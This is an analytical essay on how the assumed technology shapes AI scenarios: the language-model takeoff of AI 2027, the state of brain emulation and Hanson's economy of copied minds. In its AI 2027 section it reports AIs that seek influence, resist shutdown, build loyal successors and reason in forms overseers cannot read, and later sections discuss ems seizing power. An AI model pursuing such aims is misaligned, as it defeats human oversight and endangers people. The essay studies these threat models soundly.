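# Routes to advanced AI other than language models in AI scenarios

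## How the assumed technology shapes a scenario

A scenario is a story about how the future could plausibly go, written to help people prepare for it. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) combines the definitions planners already used into a shared one. By that definition, a scenario is a possible and plausible narrative about the future that deals with outside forces and belongs to a scenario set, a group of stories that are meaningful alternatives to one another. Governments and research groups now write scenarios about advanced AI. In most of those written since 2020, it develops from large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots.

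That supposition is a premise, and every scenario has some. EFRAG's *Scenario*, a glossary entry from the European advisory body on corporate reporting, describes a scenario as resting on a consistent set of assumptions about driving forces, such as the rate of technological change. A story about AI has to assume what kind of machine the AI is, and readers can infer this from the plot even if the writer doesn't state it.

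The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios from 2023. For the original, the office chose five "critical uncertainties" and gave each two extreme outcomes, which makes 32 combinations. It discarded the incoherent ones, narrowed the set to 13, and had experts vote for the final five. The 2026 update uses six uncertainties and groups its scenarios by whether AI progress slows, continues or takes off. The scenarios differ in the speed of progress but hardly in the kind of AI they assume. New designs appear in the "Slow Burn" scenario's outlook to 2040, where developers look for them because progress has slowed.

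*The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), states its premises more openly, listing baseline assumptions for each of its five stories. In "Plateau", AI stalls because models have used up the good data on the internet and extra computing power helps less and less. Even this failure is specific to language models, since a shortage of text would not hold back a simulated brain. CFG says it cut 25 candidate parameters to nine. None of the nine is the type of AI, but the definitions assume one. For instance, breaching the "data wall" means finding at least five times as much useful high-quality text.

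### The language-model route in outline

A large language model is a neural network, made of many simple computing units connected by adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means feeding the network data and gradually changing the parameters to improve its performance on some objective. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) estimate that training compute for leading models has grown more than fourfold a year since 2010. They call scaling up models, data and compute the central driver of the past decade's progress, but warn that the "scaling laws" linking size to performance are trends in past data, with no guarantee that they will continue.

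Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model works through a large part of the internet and learns to predict the next word or fragment of a word. This is a kind of imitation learning, because the model improves by reproducing what people wrote. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. At first the reward came mostly from people's ratings of answers, but it increasingly comes from automatic checks on tasks with a clear right answer, such as writing programs and proofs. Most of the models' knowledge still comes from pretraining, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a survey of the alternatives by the news site Transformer.

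Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects to superintelligence, which is AI far beyond human ability. A takeoff counts as sudden if it takes months or less.

In December 2026 the most capable AI systems are language models trained further with heavy reinforcement learning, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The Government Office for Science cites tests by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, in which the length of software tasks that leading models complete in about half of attempts rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

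### Four questions to ask of any route

A writer's choice of technology shapes much of the plot because it affects what is scarce, who can therefore build the system, what outsiders would see beforehand, and where the system's goals come from.

Every route is limited by some input, such as chips and electricity, training data, detailed brain scans, or an idea that nobody has had yet, and the characters will compete for it. A shortage of chips brings chip factories, export controls and power stations into the story, while a shortage of data shifts the focus to whoever can collect them. For example, Transformer describes start-ups that pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads, because systems that learn to predict the physical world need such video, which is much harder to get than text.

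The possible builders are then those who have whatever is scarce. If a training run costs billions, a handful of companies and a few states can attempt it. If the obstacle is finding an algorithm that would run on modest hardware, a university group might build advanced AI, and so might anyone who learns how the algorithm works.

Cost also affects how much warning outsiders get. Giant building projects are hard to hide, and a company that needs investors' money for years will usually want products to show for it, which outsiders can buy and test. A small project may have no large building site and no product. Warning also depends on whether an unfinished system is useful. A mediocre language model can still draft emails, so the public meets the technology long before it is dangerous, while a partial brain scan may have no customers.

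A system's goals depend on what it learned from. A machine that imitated people starts with human concepts and manners, one that learned only from reward has whatever the reward favoured, and a copied brain would presumably keep the wishes of its original. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now heads Convergent Research, told Transformer that models pretrained on human writing begin fairly close to something developers can adjust into an honest and helpful assistant. Marblestone said we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising these models first. A writer who wants a text-trained machine to turn on its makers therefore has to explain how it lost the values it picked up, whereas a machine trained only on reward may never have had them.

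### AI 2027 as the baseline

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues, follows the language-model route month by month. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and reaches superintelligence in December 2027. The scenario has two endings: the company and the government either race on, and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030, or slow down, and humans keep control. When it came out in April 2025, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. In the same team's next scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments step in.

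Computing power is the scarce resource in *AI 2027*. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2×10^25 FLOP to train. OpenBrain's public model of late 2025 takes 10^27, and its new data centres can handle 10^28. By August 2027 the company has 20% of the world's AI computing power, all American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%. Much of the politics is a struggle over these shares. The US government tightens export controls on chips and draws up plans to give rivals' data centres to OpenBrain. Chinese hawks urge action against Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made. China also steals the trained parameters of a model called Agent-2, so it doesn't need to match a training run that would have strained its resources. Russian spies steal algorithmic secrets too. These would make Russia a contender if the scenario assumed that a good idea was enough to build advanced AI, but they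 do Russia little good because it has no notable AI project of its own to use them in.

OpenBrain's rivals trail it by three to nine months. Lifland explained this choice in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI risk research. When work on the scenario began in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, mostly because it had a head start in using large amounts of compute, and the team projected that lead forward. Lifland now expects a closer race, and thinks the team could have foreseen one had they guessed that compute would not stay so concentrated.

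Outsiders get plenty of notice at first. Unreliable agents go on sale as personal assistants in mid-2025, OpenBrain releases the much better Agent-1 in early 2026, and a version ten times cheaper follows late that year. Test results also follow a trend that outsiders can track. The scenario uses METR's finding that the length of coding tasks AIs can handle doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. But in January 2027, OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself. The public sees nothing comparable until July, when the company is already using something better. Lifland told AXRP that a closer race would probably narrow this gap between internal and public models, so the size of the gap also depends partly on who has the chips.

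What makes the story fast is AI doing AI research. *AI 2027* measures this with a progress multiplier. A value of 1.5, reached in early 2026, means that a week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier is 3 in January 2027, 10 by June and about 50 by September. It covers algorithms only, which account for roughly half of ordinary progress, the other half being growth in compute. A multiplier of 10 therefore speeds up progress as a whole about fivefold. The takeoff runs through four milestones:

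| Milestone in *AI 2027* | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all the intellectual tasks in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Every intellectual task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

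In the team's more recent model, which Lifland described to AXRP, two numbers determine whether such a loop speeds up or slows down. The model measures progress in steps, each a tenfold gain in what software gets out of a given amount of compute. Each step makes the AIs better at choosing experiments, which multiplies research effort by 10^M, but it also requires the accumulated stock of research to grow by a factor of 10^β. If M is larger than β, progress accelerates. For example, with invented values of 1.5 for M and 1 for β, each step multiplies effort about thirtyfold, while the next step needs only ten times the accumulated research. The team estimates β from the history of the field since roughly 2012, which is the history of neural networks growing larger, so the estimate might be of little use for a technology with a different past.

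OpenBrain's AIs get their goals first from human text and then from further training. Pretraining gives the model a grasp of human concepts and a general ability to imitate any author. Further training then gives it a single character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. The problems begin with long reinforcement learning on hard tasks, which rewards success but can reward honesty only where the graders can tell an honest answer from one that merely looks honest. Habits such as acquiring resources and impressing people begin as means to success and become goals in themselves. After this training, Agent-3 is unreliable but not hostile. Agent-4, after more of it, wants to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it tries to build a successor loyal to itself.

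This is an answer to Marblestone's point because it describes how decent inherited traits could be lost over time, but it is a guess. Lifland recalled on AXRP that the team gave the specific goals it chose perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. He said the overall forecast of misalignment rested largely on the median view team members held beforehand.

How well people can monitor the AIs in a scenario also depends on the assumed form of the AIs' reasoning. Language models do much of their reasoning in written words, which overseers can read. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain builds models in March 2027 that instead pass long strings of numbers back to themselves. These could carry over a thousand times as much information as text, but people cannot easily interpret them. *AI 2027* acknowledges that if the AIs kept thinking in English that mostly reflected their actual reasoning, misalignment would be much easier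 to notice and the story would be more optimistic.

In *AI 2027*, technologies other than language models appear late, and AIs discover them. Agent-3 uses its knowledge of the human brain to make its successor learn more efficiently, and the planned Agent-5 is arguably a new paradigm, though it still includes neural networks. The scenario therefore depends only on language models becoming capable enough to take over AI research, because they can then discover whatever else is needed to reach superintelligence. A critic who expects language models to stall has to show that they will stall before they can take over that research.

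### Five other starting points

The alternatives differ in how closely they resemble today's language models. In comprehensive AI services, a model proposed by Eric Drexler, general intelligence is a property of many task-focused systems together, with no single agent in charge. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules, programs or proofs. World-model agents learn to predict the results of possible actions and use those predictions to plan, an approach known as model-based reinforcement learning. Brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) is Steven Byrnes's term for a future AI that uses the human brain's methods of learning without copying any particular person's brain. In his scenario, it needs little computing power. Whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a specific person's brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would.

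## Copying a human brain into a computer: the method and its progress

Whole brain emulation would produce a human-level mind without anyone having to understand intelligence in general. Engineers would copy the parts of one particular brain and their interactions, and an accurate enough copy should think as the original did. They would have to preserve and image the brain, trace its wiring, work out what each cell and connection does, run the resulting model and check it against real behaviour.

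*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the latest broad survey of the field, distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. Both match a brain's outputs, but an emulation does so by reproducing the brain's internal causes at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation can use any method. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

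### Imaging and tracing

Imaging destroys the brain. Technicians preserve its structure with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and photograph every slice with electron microscopes. Software then aligns the pictures and traces each nerve cell, or neuron, from slice to slice. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses through which they signal to one another.

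The main obstacle at this stage is speed. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that twenty of the fastest electron microscopes, running continuously, would need about four years to scan a mouse brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, scales this up to a human brain, which is some 2,400 times larger, and estimates that the scan would take 190,000 microscope-years and cost on the order of $100 billion. Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. It embeds the tissue in a gel that swells, so that light microscopes can make out synapses, and it can also label different proteins. The memo estimates that 16,000 such microscopes could scan a human brain in a year for roughly $4 billion, but this would require combining the method with faster optics that don't yet have the necessary resolution.

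The software that traces nerve fibres makes mistakes, so people have to check its work. A fibre one millimetre long runs through some 50,000 images, and a single mistake can cut it in two or join it to a neighbour. The largest piece of human brain mapped at this resolution is about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Experts took over 3.5 hours to correct each neuron, and the first release contained only 104 fully checked cells out of about 16,000.

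Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, that mapping a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for proofreading. PATHFINDER, an AI system that Januszewski and colleagues introduced in 2025, increased proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images. If that gain held for a whole mouse brain, which nobody has shown yet, proofreading would cost $80–250 million, about as much as imaging.

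### From a wiring diagram to a working model

The worm *C. elegans* is the standard example of why a connectome may not be enough to emulate a brain. Biologists published the wiring of its roughly 300 neurons in 1986, but forty years later nobody has a faithful emulation of the worm. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 of the neurons in fine detail inside a simulated body and reproduces the zigzag path worms take toward an attractive chemical. The model's synapses never change, so unlike real worms it cannot learn.

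Some of the missing information is chemical. Electron microscopes show a synapse's shape but little about its receptors, the proteins that determine how the receiving cell responds. Neurons also influence each other at a distance by releasing signalling molecules. Randi and colleagues stimulated worm neurons and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. Such molecules often made the signals differ from predictions based on the wiring. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no worm model yet includes neuropeptides, a large class of these molecules.

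Modellers can fill some gaps by recording a living animal's neurons and adjusting the model until its activity matches. But quite different settings can produce the same activity, so a match doesn't show that the model is right. Recording is also much harder in large brains. The largest recording in mice covered about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, and sampled them twice a second, which is too slow to catch individual impulses. The light used for recording scatters in deeper tissue, and according to the survey there is no foreseeable way to record every neuron of a mammal at once. For a human brain, modellers would therefore have to infer what cells do from how they look and what they contain, using rules worked out in small animals where both can be measured. Encouragingly, Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse in mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength.

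The rules by which a brain changes are probably the hardest to find. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls a model without them a "frozen-weights approximation", which might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a new memory. To find the rules, researchers would need many measurements of how a given type of neuron, in a given state, changes after given inputs. Current methods can image a synapse in enough detail only once, because they destroy it. Growing neurons in dishes and measuring them at set times would cost about $100 million for a million measurements and $5–10 billion for a hundred million, and nobody knows how many are needed. According to the memo, if the rules were slightly wrong, the result would probably be a recognisable person whose learning, emotions and personality drift, much as they might under long-term use of a drug.

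### Results in flies, fish and mice

The best evidence that wiring alone can explain a good deal of what a brain does comes from fruit flies. In 2024 Shiu and colleagues built a model from the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with over 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, slowly leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The team tuned only one number, the strength of a single synapse, and used the same value throughout. They then activated taste and touch neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on feeding and grooming. They found that 91% of the model's 164 predictions were correct. That is impressive with only one tuned number, but these circuits are well studied and link sensation to movement fairly directly. The model also has no body and cannot learn, and its neurons are silent until stimulated.

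Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, gave a fly brain model a simulated body in March 2026. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae but cannot form a memory. Lifelike movement is weak evidence of a faithful copy, because Vaxenburg and colleagues got a simulated fly to walk and fly realistically with an ordinary artificial neural network trained by imitation and reinforcement learning.

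A stricter test is to predict activity inside the brain. For a benchmark called ZAPBench, researchers recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish for about two hours. Models must predict thirty seconds of activity from the preceding ten. Current models predict the next moment more accurately than later ones. The researchers are also mapping the same fish's connectome, which should show how much knowing the wiring improves the predictions.

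In mice, the largest densely mapped volume is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and by January 2025 people had proofread about 1,700 of its nerve fibres. Models of the mouse brain cover similarly small areas. Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated about 52,000 detailed neurons of visual cortex, surrounded by 179,000 simpler ones, and tuned the connections until firing rates matched recordings. Researchers later found that the model's electrical currents did not match recordings, and had to adjust the connections again.

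Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mouse visual cortex, without modelling the wiring. The network can predict how individual neurons respond to new films. It is useful to neuroscientists, but it is a simulation. The "digital twin" of the human brain reported in The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) may also be a simulation. Scientists plan to train it on data they will collect over five years.

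### How much computing power it takes

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, produced the field's first detailed roadmap after a workshop in Oxford. Nobody knew how much detail an emulation needs, so they set out a series of levels. For each they estimated the computing power to run one brain in real time and the year in which a $1 million machine might provide it. Four of the levels show how far apart the answers are:

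| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year forecast in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Impulses between simple neurons | 10^18 | 2019 |
| Voltages and ion channels along each neuron | 10^22 | 2033 |
| The cell's chemistry as well | 10^25 | 2044 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 2111 |

Workshop participants mostly expected the answer to lie within the first three rows.

The lowest estimate of the computing power needed comes from a rough calculation. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons with some 2,000 connections each, or about 170 trillion connections. If a computer updates every connection 1,000 times a second, and each update takes an assumed ten operations, it must perform about 1.7 × 10^18 operations a second.

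The 2019 date was too early. An H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023, performs about 67 trillion operations a second on this kind of work, so reaching 10^18 would take 15,000 of them and cost far more than $1 million. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses a more realistic model, with each neuron split into five compartments, and puts the requirement at 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, the computation used to train GPT-4 would run one emulation for just over two weeks. Skipping idle synapses and using less precise numbers would save most of this computation. Memory would then be the limit, because the state of all the synapses takes up 3 to 5 petabytes. The memo estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. It projects that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, so 1% of them could run about twenty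 emulations.

Lu and colleagues ran a network of 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They based its connections on statistics from brain scans that are far too coarse to show individual synapses. Computers can therefore run a network roughly the size of a human brain, but no one has scanned a human brain in enough detail to copy it.

### Which step comes last

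An emulation needs chips, a scan of the brain and models of its cells. A scenario writer has to decide which of these will be ready last, because that determines how much warning people get.

If computing power were the last obstacle, emulation would arrive gradually. Chip prices follow trends that outsiders can track, and the first emulation would be slow and extremely expensive. Rival groups would have similar scans and models and would be waiting for chip prices to fall, so governments might have years to prepare.

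Suppose instead that the missing piece is a set of rules for how neurons learn. In this scenario, scans of dead volunteers are already in archives, and data centres built for other kinds of AI have many suitable chips. A laboratory that found the rules could go from no working emulations to hundreds as fast as it could obtain the chips, and few people would expect it. Anyone who stole the rules and a scan could do the same.

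Scanning is an intermediate case. It would require thousands of microscopes and over a thousand technicians, which would be hard to hide and which only a state or a rich company could pay for. But the owner of the first finished scan could copy the file at once, so the number of emulations might still jump.

Computing power no longer looks like the obstacle to a first emulation, and the learning rules are the biggest unknown, which seems to favour the sudden version. But that version also requires the archived scans to contain the right information. If researchers later discover that an overlooked protein matters, they cannot rescan the brain, because it no longer exists. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* therefore expects developers to emulate at least one mouse before they attempt a human. In that case the human scan would come last, and a working mouse emulation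 would give people advance warning. Zanichelli and colleagues think it would probably also trigger massive investment in human emulation.

Human brain emulation does not look close. The survey estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation a few decades away. The memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten, with no human brain scanned before then. Even superintelligent AI would need at least six months, and more likely over a year, to do the work, because it takes time to grow neurons, treat tissue and test on mice. Unless other AI stalls, emulation seems more likely to be built by advanced AI than to be the first form of it.

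### Partial success and brain-inspired AI

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, raised a different problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Research aimed at emulation might first produce neuromorphic, or brain-like, AI. Long before neuroscientists can reproduce a whole brain, they may understand enough about how brain tissue learns for engineers to copy its methods. The resulting machine would not inherit a person's wishes, and its builders might understand it poorly. Funding emulation in the hope of safer AI could therefore produce a more dangerous kind. Bostrom added that even if emulations came first, people would probably still face a second transition later, to artificial superintelligence.

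The state of the field gives this worry some support. The main piece missing from emulation is a learning rule, which is also the piece AI designers could use most easily, because it could work in any network, whereas a connectome describes one individual. A laboratory might have such a rule years before anyone scans a human brain.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation would bring AGI forward by only about a day on average, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and emulation is a small part of neuroscience. This estimate is weak reassurance, because it comes from the memo's appendices, which its author describes as mostly written by Anthropic's model Claude, and because a low average is compatible with a small chance of one very useful discovery.

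Others doubt that brain-inspired AI would be worse. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values. That would depend on whether the designers copy the sources of human motives along with the learning algorithms. The worry is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2014, because language models have become highly capable without a map of any brain. A partial result from neuroscience would now have to improve on these models to change who builds advanced AI or when.

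## The economy of copied minds

A finished brain emulation would be a file, and anyone who had the file and enough chips could run another copy of the same person. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has worked out in detail what this would do to an economy. He published a sketch in 1994 and a full scenario in *The Age of Em* (2016). He calls an emulated person an "em".

Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive, so ems have plenty of work. He then applies standard economics, psychology and physics, usually assuming competitive markets and little regulation.

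### From a copied brain to an em city

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) compares emulation to moving a program to a new kind of machine without understanding how it works. Engineers could make small tweaks to an emulated mind but could not redesign it, so it would have a human personality and human motives. Hanson's forecasts depend on this similarity, because it lets him apply what economists and psychologists know about people to emulated minds.

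An employer who can hire any number of copies of the best candidate has little reason to hire the second best. Hanson therefore expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people, who would be as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. The copies of one person form a clan, whose members trust each other more than identical twins do and often share finances and legal liability. Much of the work falls to "spurs", copies that start in the morning and end or retire when they finish the day's task. Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a spur as something they choose not to remember rather than as a death.

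Ems can also run at different speeds, and the cost of running one is roughly proportional to its speed. Hanson expects a typical em to think about 1,000 times faster than a human. Light travels 15 kilometres and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which such an em experiences as a tenth of a second. Over longer distances, the delay would disturb a conversation even in virtual reality. Ems who work together therefore need their hardware close together, in a few hot, dense cities where cooling pipes fill about half the volume.

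Humans live outside these cities and live off their investments. They cannot compete for jobs, but at the start they own all the land, shares and patents, and even a small part of a fast-growing economy would make them rich. People who own nothing but their ability to work would need help. In 1994 Hanson suggested taxing uploads (his earlier word for ems) and their copies, rather than banning them, to compensate people who would otherwise lose out.

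### Why wages fall to the cost of hardware

Hanson told Gizmodo that once factories can make em computers quickly, an em's wage would equal the cost of renting and running its hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever more is needed to get two productive ems to compete for the job.

His 1994 essay used contract lawyers as the example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clients spend $10 billion a year on contract law whatever the price, and 100,000 human lawyers earn $100,000 each. One good lawyer then becomes an em, and the hardware and energy for a copy running at human speed cost $10,000 a year. Investors can pay for copies and keep part of what they earn:

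| Lawyers, human and em | Yearly wage | Yearly surplus from one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 200,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| 500,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $10,000 | None |

Copying stops at a million lawyers, when the wage barely covers the cost of running a copy. By then the human lawyers have left the profession, because few of them can live on $10,000. Training adds little to the cost of each copy, since $1 million spent training the original would come to one dollar per copy. If the price of hardware then halved, the wage would halve again and the number of lawyers would double. Real markets would be less tidy, but Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the hardware cost once there are scans of 1,000 competing workers and 1,000 useful tweaks.

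Most people might refuse to make copies on these terms, but a few willing ones would be enough. To agree, a lawyer need only think that the copy's life would be worth living. Lenders would look for such people, whose copies would multiply, so most ems would soon descend from those most willing to accept a hard or short life. Only worldwide limits on copying could prevent this, and governments would need intensive surveillance to enforce them. Hanson adds that ems who are poor in this sense need not be hungry, ill or in pain.

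The wage argument would also apply to other kinds of AI. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work and finds that wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce what a human does. Epoch AI, a research group, considers it highly plausible that human wages will eventually fall below subsistence, with land and energy as the final limits. Emulation adds a workforce of people, or at least of something that behaves exactly like them.

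Cheap ems are a long way off, however. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* allows 10,000 to 40,000 H100s for each emulation. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, these would cost $175–700 million a year. That cost would have to fall by a factor of roughly 2,000 to 7,000 before an em could undercut a lawyer earning $100,000 a year. If the price of computing halved every two years, this would take more than two decades.

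### Why growth speeds up

A country that doubled its machines today would not double its output, because it would have no more workers to run them, and new workers take about twenty years to raise and train. An em economy can make workers in factories, just as it makes machines, so it can double both and then use the larger output to double them again.

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* puts this into a standard growth model. Output Y depends on general technology A, labour L, computers M and all other capital K:

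Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If a is the yearly growth of general technology, h that of the human population and p the rate at which computer prices fall, the economy settles at a growth rate of

g = (a + αh + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

Once machines can do any human job, labour behaves like one more kind of computer. Its exponent α joins γ, and the growth rate becomes

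g = (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson chose cautious values: 0.25 for α, 0.5 for β, 0.02 for γ, 1% for a and 1.5% for h. Computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35%. The first formula then gives growth of 4.3% a year, so the economy doubles every 16 years. The second gives 45% a year, so the economy doubles every 18 months. About half of the change comes from the numerator, where labour growth now depends on how fast computer prices fall instead of on slow population growth. That alone would raise growth to about 22%. The smaller denominator roughly doubles this, because the economy can now reinvest its output in every major input.

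Even if customers insist on humans for certain services and α falls only to 0.05, the economy in the model doubles every 27 months. But the model assumes that firms can make new capital instantly, that nothing wears out, and that more of one input can always make up for less of another.

Even so, 18 months is much slower than the few weeks in *The Age of Em*. Hanson bases the faster figure on two other arguments, which his colleague Bryan Caplan quotes in a review for the economics website Econlib. The first is that some 3D printers can print half of their own parts in about three days, so if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in five weeks. The second is that growth accelerated enormously when foragers became farmers and again when farming gave way to industry, and another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month.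 Hanson settled on one month.

This estimate has much weaker support than the formal model. An economy needs mines, power stations and building sites as well as printers, and two earlier jumps are very little data from which to predict a third. A scenario writer who wants explosive growth could use the 18-month figure, and the world would still change beyond recognition within a decade.

### Who builds it, what outsiders see and what goes wrong

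The first powerful actors would be the firms that scan brains and the investors who own or finance the first copies. Hanson argued in 1994 that if scanning stayed expensive, copies of the first few dozen people scanned might fill almost every job, because they would have a long lead in experience. He concluded that delaying the technology would make the transition worse, because computers would keep improving in the meantime. The first copies would then be cheaper and faster, and the transition would be more sudden and more unequal.

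A country's importance in an em economy would depend mainly on what it permits. Hanson predicted, in a question session reproduced in Afflictor's *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*, that most places would go slowly, with commissions and small trials, while a few would let ems multiply, perhaps just through neglect. Those few would soon dominate the world economy. Ems might resent the places that had held them back and even retaliate.

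Later, clans would hold much of the power. A clan with a million members could act together in politics and business. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate em cities and firms. He thinks one vote per em would work badly, presumably because a clan could add voters by copying its members, and he considers weighting votes by how fast each em runs.

Besides animal emulations and cheaper scanning, outsiders can watch how the yearly cost of running one em compares with a skilled worker's salary, a warning sign that follows from Hanson's wage argument. As long as an em costs hundreds of millions of dollars a year, the first few would be scientific curiosities or extremely expensive researchers. Mass copying starts when the cost falls to the level of the salary.

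The safety problems differ from those of *AI 2027*. Each em would start with its original's values, but competition would favor some ems over others, so the population might drift far from ordinary human wishes even if each em stayed true to its original. Hanson wrote in 1994 that lenders would seek out people with "the most extreme and pliable values", and that someone might try the equivalent of drugs or torture on copies, restarting from an identical mind after each attempt. He did not advocate this, but thought that if it worked, somebody would do it.

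Ems would also be easy to abuse. A thief who stole one copy could run millions of duplicates as slaves on hidden computers, and torture would leave no physical mark. Deletion would be routine too. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, describes ems being erased when they become too inflexible to support themselves, though Hanson also thinks retirement at a slow running speed would be very cheap. If ems have experiences, mistreatment on this scale would be a moral catastrophe even if every human prospered.

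Ems and humans might also come into conflict. In 1994 Hanson advised integrating ems as fully as possible, so that they live, work and do business through the same institutions as everyone else. He argued that societies contain many groups that could seize power if they coordinated, but that violence is more common between groups that live apart. By this argument, taxing ems especially heavily or treating them as property might provoke the revolt people fear. Yet *The Age of Em* describes little such integration, since its ems live in separate cities and experience a thousand years for each human one.

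### Caplan's objections

Caplan grants that emulation might be possible but rejects much of what Hanson infers from it. One of his objections is that employers would choose to copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. In that case, Caplan argued in an exchange that Hanson recounts in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, at least 90% of the details in Hanson's book *The Age of Em* are wrong. Hanson replied in *My Questions For Bryan* that few of the details depend on how docile ems are, within the usual human range. In *Caplan on Age of Em* he pointed out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850 and were still recognisably human. Hanson's reply seems right for what the book says about wages and cities, but very docile ems would make its chapters on love, religion and politics less accurate.

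Caplan also expects ems to be slaves. He wrote for Econlib (2016) that most people would not regard them as human and would treat them much as we treat characters in video games. When Hanson said that employers rarely find pain useful as a motivator, Caplan answered that this is because free workers can quit. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and built a bomb quickly under threat of death. In a further reply on Econlib (2016), he added that owners would know exactly how productive each em could be, so they could set harsh targets without punishing workers at random.

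Hanson answers that slavery has been uncommon in history even where competition was strong, and that fear is a poor motivator for creative work. He also argues that if an em earns only what its hardware costs, owning one brings almost no profit. In the lawyer example, though, earnings fall that low only at the end. The first copies yield $90,000 a year each, and lawmakers would be deciding the legal status of ems during that early period. An owner could also test whether cruelty is profitable by running two copies of the same em under different treatment. The outcome therefore depends heavily on law. Caplan has offered to bet that no country with more than 10 million people will give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States will not extend its constitutional ban on slavery to AIs (Econlib, 2017).

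Caplan argues, against Hanson, that the ems' speed puts human property at risk. If each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of seizing what humans own, and a hundred generations pass in one human year, the chance that at least one does so that year is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 40%. In a short summary for Econlib, Caplan adds that the risk would probably rise over time, as ems develop a separate identity and humans contribute nothing but ownership.

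The calculation is too simple because it treats generations as independent, with the same odds each time. Laws and alliances can last for many generations, and a takeover needs weapons and factories, which don't run a thousand times faster just because their owners think faster. But Hanson concedes much of the point. He calls a comfortable human retirement "a reasonable hope" and says little about what follows the em era, which he expects to last only a year or two. After the two men debated in 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib (2016) that Hanson saw a 30% chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year of their creation. Hanson commented that he had meant to say at most 30%.

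Caplan thinks humans would be safe, because he expects docile ems. His two objections therefore describe different outcomes. If ems are robot-like, humans stay in charge, but if ems are as human as Hanson supposes, the first generation to meet them is in great danger. The choice of whom to copy would then be the main safety decision in the scenario.

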